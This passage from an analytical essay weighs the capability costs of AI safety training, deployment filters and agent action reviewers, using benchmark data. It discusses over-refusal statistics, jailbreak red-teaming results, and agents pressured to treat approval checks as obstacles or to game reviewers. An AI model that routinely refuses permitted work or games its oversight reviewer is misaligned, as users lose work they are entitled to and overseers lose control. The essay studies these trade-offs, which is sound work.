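NSPO reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 14% to 0.5%. The model scored 82.0 on GSM8K, 75.1 on MATH and 39.0 on OlympiadBench, all slightly above its original scores. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the largest loss in mathematics was 0.7 points, on OlympiadBench. The mathematics questions used to build K came from a collection of grade-school problems, so protecting easy mathematics seems to have protected harder mathematics too. But when the researchers collected inputs from more questions, the models kept more of their general ability and became less safe, because protecting more skills leaves fewer directions in which to train safety. This is a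 mild form of the conflict that Soares expects, though at the scale of these tests NSPO could still improve safety while preserving mathematical ability.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents a method, OGPSA, that calculates gradients on a few hundred general examples and removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along them. It recalculates these gradients during training because the directions that matter change. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OGPSA raised IFEval from 57.3 back to 63.0 and SimpleQA from 0.8 to 3.6, while GPQA had no loss to recover. In a related experiment, recovery depended on the choice of examples. Safety training lowered SimpleQA from 3.3 to 1.6, and protecting helpfulness alone brought it back only to 1.9, while protecting truthfulness brought it back to 3.2. Developers could therefore miss damage to a skill that their examples do not represent.

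Reinforcement learning avoids imitation altogether. Jia and colleagues trained models on STAR-1's prompts without its answers, scoring the models' own responses with a general reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 46.3 to 49.5 on AIME24, and Qwen3-8B rose from 40.6 to 44.1 on AIME25. Both models became safer than the versions fine-tuned on STAR-1. The largest loss on any benchmark was 1.2 points, on GPQA.

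*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with gradient projection. Its safety reward has four parts: whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe help. Another language model assigns these rewards, although the paper calls them verifiable. Only the rewards for mathematics and code come from mechanical checks.

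They change the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, replacing it with

gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ ÷ ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ,

where ‖gᵣ‖ is the length of gᵣ. For example, imagine a model with two weights, a reasoning gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so the plain safety update would increase the reasoning error. The formula changes the safety gradient to (0, 2), which leaves the first weight alone. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss is at most a sum of terms proportional to the square of each step's size. The guarantee covers the reasoning tasks used in training, so it doesn't extend to every hard problem.

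The table compares scores before and after training on three models. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Model size | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 79.8 → 77.8 | 30.0 → 33.3 | 13.3 → 13.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 → 93.1 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 39.8 → 33.7 |
| 14 billion | 94.0 → 93.2 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 50.0 → 51.2 |

None of the models scored lower on AIME24. The 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer of the 166 programming problems, which could be due to chance. Without the projection step, it scored 90.6 on MATH500 and 32.5 on LiveCodeBench, so projection made only a small difference. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the models practised mathematics and programming during the same training, which could have hidden a loss.

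### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments use models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and all add safety training to a model that can already reason or follow instructions. A frontier developer can start safety training earlier and mix it with other training, use far more data and check for damage along the way. Results from fine-tuning a small model on 1,000 refusals may therefore be better evidence of what careless fine-tuning does than of how safety training affects a commercial model.

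Larger models seem to lose less. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, SafeChain lowered MATH500 scores by 14.3 points on the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, 6.2 points on the 1.7 billion model and 1.3 points on the 8 billion model. Much of the difference between models arises because the larger ones score close to 100%. In log-odds, the losses were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.37. Frontier models can now solve problems far harder than those in these benchmarks, so testing whether they lose most near the limit of their ability would require much harder problems.

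Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. After training, its reasoning correctly identified the risks in 73% of harmful prompts, up from 38%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Their method can therefore work on a very large model without much loss of knowledge, but MMLU is too easy to show how the training affected the model's hardest reasoning.

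The repaired constraints may also be too weak to test Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which concerns constraints that hold under pressure. After OPSA training, Qwen3-8B resisted more than 99% of individual attempts with jailbreak prompts written by people, but at least one prompt worked for 62% of the harmful behaviours tested. Sun and colleagues' method resisted an average of 97% of attempts across three automated attacks. Even so, refusing a harmful request does not require a model to give up a useful plan during a long project, which is where Soares expects a firm constraint to interfere with general reasoning.

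A more direct test would compare a laboratory's released model with its helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. None of the six studies makes this comparison. If the released model scored lower on hard problems unrelated to misuse, that would suggest that safety training had damaged its reasoning and not merely made it refuse. The two versions would need the same pretraining and the same training in mathematics and programming. Otherwise, practice on those subjects could hide the damage, as it may have done in *SAVeR²*.

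## Do filters on deployed models fall hardest on difficult work?

Unlike safety training, a filter cannot damage the main model's reasoning. It lowers performance only on the requests it stops, and the size of the loss depends on what the user gets instead. This loss is unusually easy to study in two products that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had filters for several dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those filters and was available only to vetted organisations.

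### How the filters work

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as distillation (collecting Fable 5's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers it and the user sees a notice. A program that connects to Fable 5 directly receives a refusal naming the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and its developer can set it to send the request to another model.

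Another filter covers work on building advanced language models. Its first version changed what the main model could do while it was running. In the system card, a report on tests of the two products, Anthropic acknowledges that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. It later replaced this design with an ordinary fallback.

Anthropic deliberately set its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless as well as those that are clearly harmful, and it calls this extra band the safety margin. A hypothetical classifier might score each request for danger from 0 to 100. If it blocks everything above 80, it catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. If it blocks everything above 50, it catches 99% and blocks 5%. The wider margin lets through a tenth as many harmful requests but produces five times as many false positives.

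Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's filter is meant to block the first two, which are prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a network to test it. It also blocks a large fraction of the third group, low-risk work such as scanning public systems. The fourth group is harmless work, such as ordinary debugging, which the filter should let through but sometimes blocks because of its safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, the filter initially blocked almost everything.

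Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a much more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a larger performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax.

The filters were hard to defeat. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many different tasks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. Soares's argument implies that a constraint this firm would have to weaken a system's general methods. A filter avoids that problem by working outside the model. It is hard to defeat because it blocks broadly, so it also blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. These tests involved people trying to misuse the model, so they are little evidence about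 a model that is itself trying to get past a check.

### Scores with and without the filters

The system card gives scores for both products on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and SWE-bench Pro has harder ones that require larger changes across several files. In OSWorld-Verified, the model operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands. Fable 5 ran with its filters on and Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

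| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

The filters did not lower scores more on SWE-bench Pro than on the easier SWE-bench Verified, and the difference on each is small enough to be chance. The only sizeable loss was on Terminal-Bench, where a filter interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials and Opus 4.8 completed them. If the other trials went as well as Mythos 5's, the entire 3.7-point loss came from the interrupted trials, and their success rate was about 18 points lower than it would have been without the filter (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

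That loss is larger than a switch to Opus 4.8 would normally cause. Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark, so using it for a random fifth of the trials would have lowered the score by about 1 point. The filter may have stopped the tasks on which Mythos 5 had its largest lead, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task. The difference could also be partly luck. Each product made 445 attempts, and if these were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall loss would run from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 8. The true margin of error is probably smaller, because both products attempted the same tasks five times each.

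Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 on another benchmark, ProgramBench, because the cybersecurity filter blocks the kind of work it tests. A model receives a working program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The exercise is harmless, since the originals are open-source programs such as the database SQLite. Mythos 5 passed 84 to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed 79 to 88%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 would therefore lower the score by about 5 points, while a refusal would leave the user with no program.

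Three of the four paired benchmarks are about programming, and none is about biology or chemistry, which the filters covered most broadly. The system card gives only Mythos 5's scores for the hardest mathematics and physics tests.

### Refusals and fallbacks fall on different tasks

Whether a filter costs more on hard tasks depends partly on what happens after it blocks a request. Let q be the share of tasks that the filter flags at some level of difficulty, s₀ the main model's success rate there, and s_b the backup model's. If the flagged tasks are typical of their level, the capability cost is

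- q × s₀ if the user gets a refusal
- q × (s₀ − s_b) if the backup model answers.

Refusals lower the success rate by the most percentage points on easy tasks, because the main model would have completed nearly all of them. If the filter sends tasks to a backup model instead, the success rate falls little on easy tasks, because the backup can do them too. It falls more on tasks that the main model can do but the backup often cannot, and doesn't fall on tasks too hard for both.

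The system card's scores show how large this effect could be. For illustration, the last two columns of the table assume that a filter flags one task in ten on every benchmark. USAMO is a mathematics olympiad for high-school students, RiemannBench is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and BioMysteryBench is a biology benchmark with an easier and a harder set.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Points lost to refusals | Points lost to fallbacks |
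|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 88.6 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 69.2 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| USAMO 2026 | 99.8 | 96.7 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| RiemannBench | 55.0 | 34.0 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, easier set | 83.9 | 80.4 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| BioMysteryBench, harder set | 46.1 | 40.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

In each field, refusals would lower scores more on the easier benchmark, and fallbacks would lower them more on the harder one. Anthropic's launch announcement similarly reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. But whether the lead grows depends on the scale used to measure it. In log-odds, Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is almost the same on the two biology benchmarks (0.24 and 0.25), and in software and mathematics it is larger on the easier benchmark.

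Outside tests confirm that refusals can lower a model's score much more than fallbacks do. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, met frequent refusals when it tested Fable 5, so it had Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions used in the safety-training experiments. That is within a point of the 94.1% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5. Vals AI also calculated scores that count each refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. This lowered the GPQA score to 55.56%, a loss of about 75 correct answers, but lowered the Vals Index, a composite of tests of economically useful work, only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

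GPQA is an easy test for current models, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting it because scores are so close to the maximum. Refusals therefore lowered Fable 5's reported scores most on questions it could nearly always answer.

### Difficulty, length or subject

Anthropic reported at launch that filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Trigger rates varied widely across benchmarks. Most of the figures below are for Fable 5 at its June launch, but the SRE Bench figure is for its successor, Fable 5.1.

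| Where | Share affected |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 2% of tasks |
| Ordinary use | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten benchmarks) | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | About 35% of tasks |
| SRE Bench (keeping computer systems running) | 74% of tasks |

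The figures do not all measure the same thing. One session can contain many requests, and one long task can involve many steps, any of which a filter might stop. Still, the figures vary too widely for this to be the main explanation.

Task length alone does not explain the fallbacks either, since a short biology question was more likely to trigger a filter than a long business task. Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that tests models, recorded most of its fallbacks on science questions, which take one answer each. It recorded a fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, where an agent does realistic professional work.

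Filters affected about a third of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, but this seems to reflect the tasks' subjects more than their difficulty. The Batch reports that the filters flagged the exam's science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The tasks are also long, which may have added to the total, because a longer task gives the filters more to check.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous experiment, separates subject from difficulty more cleanly. It used 15 harmless multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and ran each one in a separate session with the same instructions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

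| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Chance could explain the difference between high-school biology and virology, but not the difference between biology and mathematics. The experiment included no hard mathematics, so it can't show whether a difficult enough problem in a harmless subject would also set off a filter. Vals AI's results suggest that it would not. The benchmarks it lists as most affected are Terminal-Bench, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU, which all include technical or scientific material. ProofBench, a test of mathematical proofs on which Fable 5 scored 77%, is not among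 them. The launch filters therefore affected easy biology heavily and hard mathematics little, as the subject-matter claim predicts.

Anthropic later ran what amounts to a second experiment. It suspended access to both products in June and then brought Fable 5 back with an additional cybersecurity filter. Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks, had tested the model in June and tested it again after the change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports these scores:

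| Test | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| Software: diagnosing faults from a system's logs and measurements | 69.7 | 50.3 |
| Professional tasks for agents | 43.6 | 43.3 |

Almost all of the loss was on fault diagnosis, the test on which the June model had scored highest. The filter may be more likely to classify diagnosis as an attack, because an intruder also inspects a running system for weak points. Scores on the professional tasks, which took the agent about 14 steps and 1.3 million tokens each, barely changed. This is evidence against the prediction that tightening a constraint hurts hard tasks first. Anthropic might have made other changes, so the comparison is not perfectly paired, but the steady score on professional tasks makes a general decline in the model unlikely.

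In one part of cybersecurity, the filter blocks requests based on their difficulty. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to find flaws in their own software, so it doesn't try to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can find. But it does try to block searches for flaws that no other such model would find, including very complex ones that usually only top security experts can identify. The filter may therefore allow the easier of two requests about the same program and block the harder one, even if both have the same honest purpose.

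Anthropic judges a capability's danger by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, and this reasoning could apply to other subjects. Its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. If developers set their filters by this standard, each task will become available once other tools can do it, while the filters will keep blocking whatever only the newest models can do. In dangerous subjects, the filters would then always restrict the hardest work most.

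### Why diverted and untouched tasks are hard to compare

One way to estimate a filter's effect is to compare the tasks it interrupted with those it left alone. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough data to do this for two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the fallback models helped on 23 of 267 attempts. Counting those 23 as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, which means 16 of them succeeded. The same calculation lowers the SRE Bench score from 22.90% to 10.69%. The table also includes figures from The Batch for Agents' Last Exam.

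| Benchmark | Untouched tasks | Diverted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 86% | 70% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 42% | 16% |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | 22.8% | 17.6% |

The diverted tasks had worse results every time, but the filter diverted them because of their content, so they may have been harder for any model. On SRE Bench, for example, the filter may have stopped complicated investigations and let simple repairs through. Fable 5.1 might then have failed most of the diverted tasks even without a filter, in which case the gap between 42% and 16% greatly overstates the filter's effect.

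Running another system on both groups can help show whether the diverted tasks were harder. The Batch's account of Agents' Last Exam allows a rough version of this comparison. It appears to give GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, a score of 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed without interruption and 24.0% on all tasks. GPT-5.5 must then have done slightly better on the diverted tasks than on the rest, so they were probably not harder. This suggests that the fallback, rather than the tasks' difficulty, lowered Fable 5's score on them by about 5 points.

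However, these figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, Fable 5's overall score should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or about 21%, but The Batch reports 22.0%, which would mean that only about 15% were diverted. Some of the 35% may have ended in refusals that the evaluators counted separately. Depending on the true share diverted, the loss over the whole benchmark was about 1 to 2 points.

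Leaving out the blocked tasks creates a different problem, because it can inflate the filtered model's score. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on everyday programming scenarios. On the 917 that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. The comparison left out another 26 that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 did not. If those 26 count as zeros, Fable 5's score drops to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then score higher, provided it did about as well on those scenarios as on the rest.

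Anthropic could answer this question for its own tests by publishing Mythos 5's score on each task that triggered Fable 5's filters. Readers could then use difficulty ratings from other models to check whether those tasks were harder, and see how much lower the fallback model scored on each. Outside evaluators cannot do this without access to Mythos 5. They can at least record which filter stopped each task, because the UK AI Security Institute's testing software now logs the policy area behind each refusal. The software also lets them choose the fallback model.

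### Narrower filters and vetted users

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, help students with biology, and support doctors in more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology, and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

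The update greatly reduced false positives, but it probably also changed which biology tasks the filter affected most. In June, the filter blocked school questions at least as often as advanced ones. From August, it let most everyday questions through but continued to block research. Nobody has published fallback rates by difficulty since the change, but Anthropic's description implies that the filter now blocks harder biology tasks more often than easier ones, even though it blocks far fewer tasks overall. More precise filters in other dangerous subjects should have the same effect.

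Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In tests by Artificial Analysis, fallback models produced about 4% of the text across its Intelligence Index, a figure not directly comparable with Fable 5's 8%, which was a share of tasks. On Vals AI's SRE Bench, the cybersecurity filter still affected most work of some kinds. LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, found that refusals also remained common in its field. Its *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that, on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. A user without a fallback loses that work as well as the answer.

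A better backup model reduces the performance loss from each fallback. Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, only 3 points below Fable 5.1, and the two were nearly tied on professional tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also has no biology fallback of its own, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that subject. But the gap is wider than these averages suggest in the subjects where the filters apply. Anthropic reports in its system card for the 5.1 models that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test. A model qualifies as a safe backup because it is weaker at the dangerous work, so a large part of the performance loss will remain however good the backup is at everything else.

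Vals AI tested Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Counting fallbacks as failures lowered Opus 5's Terminal-Bench score from 84.64% to 81.27%, but lowered its MMLU Pro score by only 0.01 points. The fallback models have filters too, and by late 2026 Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models also had classifiers that could decline requests.

For some users, Anthropic removes the filters instead of improving them. Mythos 5 first went to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software, and the company planned a similar arrangement for biologists. Two programmes were open to applicants when Anthropic released the 5.2 models in November. Security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for advanced capabilities in several models, including Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Researchers in biology and medicine can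 apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers more permissive filters. The biology filter may reduce the model's capability very little for a virologist in the programme, while one outside it who asks Fable the same question may still get an answer from the weaker model.

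## Do rules and interruptions add up over long tasks?

Anthropic's filters blocked short biology questions more often than long business tasks, so length alone does not determine how much a safeguard interferes. But an agent may take hundreds of actions on one task. If a safeguard checks every action, even a very low false-positive rate could lead it to block a harmless action in most long tasks.

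### From a blocked step to a failed task

If a safeguard wrongly blocks each step with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong block in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At f = 0.1%, this is 1% for 10 steps, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

Tasks would fail this often only if blocks were spread evenly across tasks and every block made its task fail. In practice, blocks cluster by topic, as the fallbacks of Claude Fable 5 did. Suppose all the wrong blocks fall on 1% of tasks, where each step has a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked. The average rate is still 0.1% per step, but the other 99% of tasks are never wrongly blocked, however long they are.

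A blocked agent can also take another route. If this works nine times in ten, the chance that a given step ends the task falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The table compares the three cases.

| Steps | At least one block, spread evenly | At least one block, all in 1% of tasks | Task ends, spread evenly but agent gets past 90% of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
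| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Some blocks only pause the work until a person approves the action. These pauses add up but do not compound. If each step takes a minute, and one step in 1,000 waits half an hour for approval, waiting adds an average of 3% to the time a task takes, whether it has 10 steps or 10,000. A delay makes a task fail only if the task misses a deadline or the user gives up.

### What approvals cost coding agents

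Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. In its newer auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, but riskier actions such as shell commands do. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first one flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

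At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent has a 33% chance of at least one wrong denial in 100 reviewed actions and a 98% chance in 1,000. Most of these denials do little damage, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method, usually needing only one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. An agent would need about 5,000 reviewed actions, on average, to collect 20 wrong denials. But a task that can't be done without a forbidden action could produce three denials in a row within minutes, so the limits are more likely to stop a short task of this kind than a long ordinary task.

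OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it may act freely. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Some of the seven denials may have been correct, so they do not give a false-positive rate.

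Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 actions, or once every 14 actions overall, compared with about once every 3,300 under Auto-review. Neither company's report gives an average waiting time, but if each interruption lasted 10 minutes, a run of 1,000 actions would wait 12 hours under manual approval and an average of 3 minutes under Auto-review.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on the work. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of 128 prompts that varied in how clear the request was, how many objects it affected and how risky the setting was. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, or 20%, and missed 81% of the unacceptable ones. The test was small and concentrated on doubtful cases, but its false-positive rate was fifty times the one Anthropic measured on everyday work, which suggests that blocks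 cluster in ambiguous and risky tasks. At the software company Gusto, only about 10% of sessions included any denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Manual approval also becomes less reliable on long tasks because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. As a session goes on, manual approval therefore adds more waiting time but gives less protection. Business users of auto mode also produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although the teams that adopted it may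 have differed in other ways.

These products also face the problem Soares described. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate reviewer partly because an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. They stop a run after repeated denials to make it harder for Codex to game the reviewer. The evidence that approvals disrupt everyday coding very little therefore comes from agents that mostly accept a refusal. A reviewer might have to block more actions if agents tried harder to get around it.

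### A constant chance of failure

Agents fail at long tasks even without safeguards, and any block that ends a task adds to those failures. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model uses data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

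In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt) = (½)^(t ÷ h),

where λ is the hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of time, and h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one day's work 50% of the time completes two days' work 25% of the time. The longest task an agent can complete with probability p is h × ln p ÷ ln ½. For 80% reliability this is about a third of the half-life, and for 99% it is about a seventieth.

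Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. A safeguard that ends tasks at a constant rate μ would raise the hazard rate from λ to λ + μ. For example, it might shorten an agent's half-life from 60 minutes to 50:

| Task length | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Loss in log-odds |
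|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89.1% | 87.1% | 2.0 | 2% | 0.19 |
| 1 hour | 50.0% | 43.5% | 6.5 | 13% | 0.26 |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.7 | 43% | 0.58 |

As tasks get longer, the loss grows both as a share of successes and in log-odds, but in percentage points it is largest on medium-length tasks.

Later data fit the constant rate only roughly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's report on its data, found that the task length for 80% success was a quarter to a sixth of the length for 50% success, where Ord's model predicts about a third. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in favour of a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

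S(t) = e^(−(t ÷ s)ᵏ)

Here, s sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The best-fitting k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

But a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Overall success is 58% at one hour and 36% at four hours. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 58% success at one hour would mean only 12% at four. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

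Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the hazard changes within a task, and showed that repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant within every task, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on a single run of a two-hour task, provided that the runs are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In METR's earlier data, the five strongest models succeeded on both runs more often than they succeeded on a single run of a task twice as long. Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks and some evidence that it rises for the strongest models. In the later data, the evidence of a rise disappears when the analysis includes only tasks on which people had been timed.

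Even a rising rate would have two possible explanations. Early mistakes may make later ones more likely, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which varied task length within each task family across 10,664 runs. A constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then dropped sharply. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, where one wrong edit spoils every later step, and slowest on a task that required following chains of references. A wrongly blocked step should likewise do more damage when later steps depend on it.

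### Agents with many rules to follow

An agent with a rule in its instructions may obey it and perform somewhat worse, or break it and finish the task anyway. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three web agents on 375 office tasks in a code-hosting site, an online shop's back office and a customer database. The tasks came with 3,057 rules, such as "never delete records" or a requirement to ask the user before submitting a form. The agents could see the rules at every step.

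Levy and colleagues measured each agent's completion rate, which includes every task it completed, and its completion under policy, which includes only the tasks it completed without breaking any rules.

| Agent | Completion rate | Completion under policy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% |

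On average, agents broke a rule in 38% of the tasks they completed. WebVoyager had the smallest gap, which Levy and colleagues attribute to it being a weak agent that seldom got far enough for the rules to apply.

The agents had the same rules under both scores, so the scores are not a paired comparison. The gap shows how many completions would be lost if every violation ended the task. An agent whose forbidden action was blocked might find a permitted one, so enforcement could reduce completions by less than 38%.

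Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one kind of rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while the raw completion rate stayed almost flat. Violations seem to add up, but more slowly than the formula for independent steps implies. If the raw rate was 24.3% throughout, agents followed a single rule in about 75% of completed tasks. With six independent rules of that kind, they would follow all six in 0.75⁶, or 18%, of completed tasks, and completion under policy would be about 4%. The smaller fall suggests that an agent that breaks one rule on a task often breaks others.

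The number of rules also rose with difficulty. In the customer database, easy tasks had an average of 7.0 rules, medium ones 11.4 and hard ones 18.6. An agent that broke more rules on the hard tasks might have done so because the work was harder or because there were more rules to break.

Models may follow instructions less reliably when a task requires difficult reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduces MathIF, a test of whether models follow a user's constraints while solving mathematics problems. Longer reasoning, and training meant to improve reasoning, often made models worse at following the constraints. If the same is true of safety rules, comparing scores alone will understate how much the rules reduce performance on hard tasks, because models will follow them less often. Researchers therefore need to report compliance alongside the score at each level of difficulty.

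### Plans fixed before the agent sees the data

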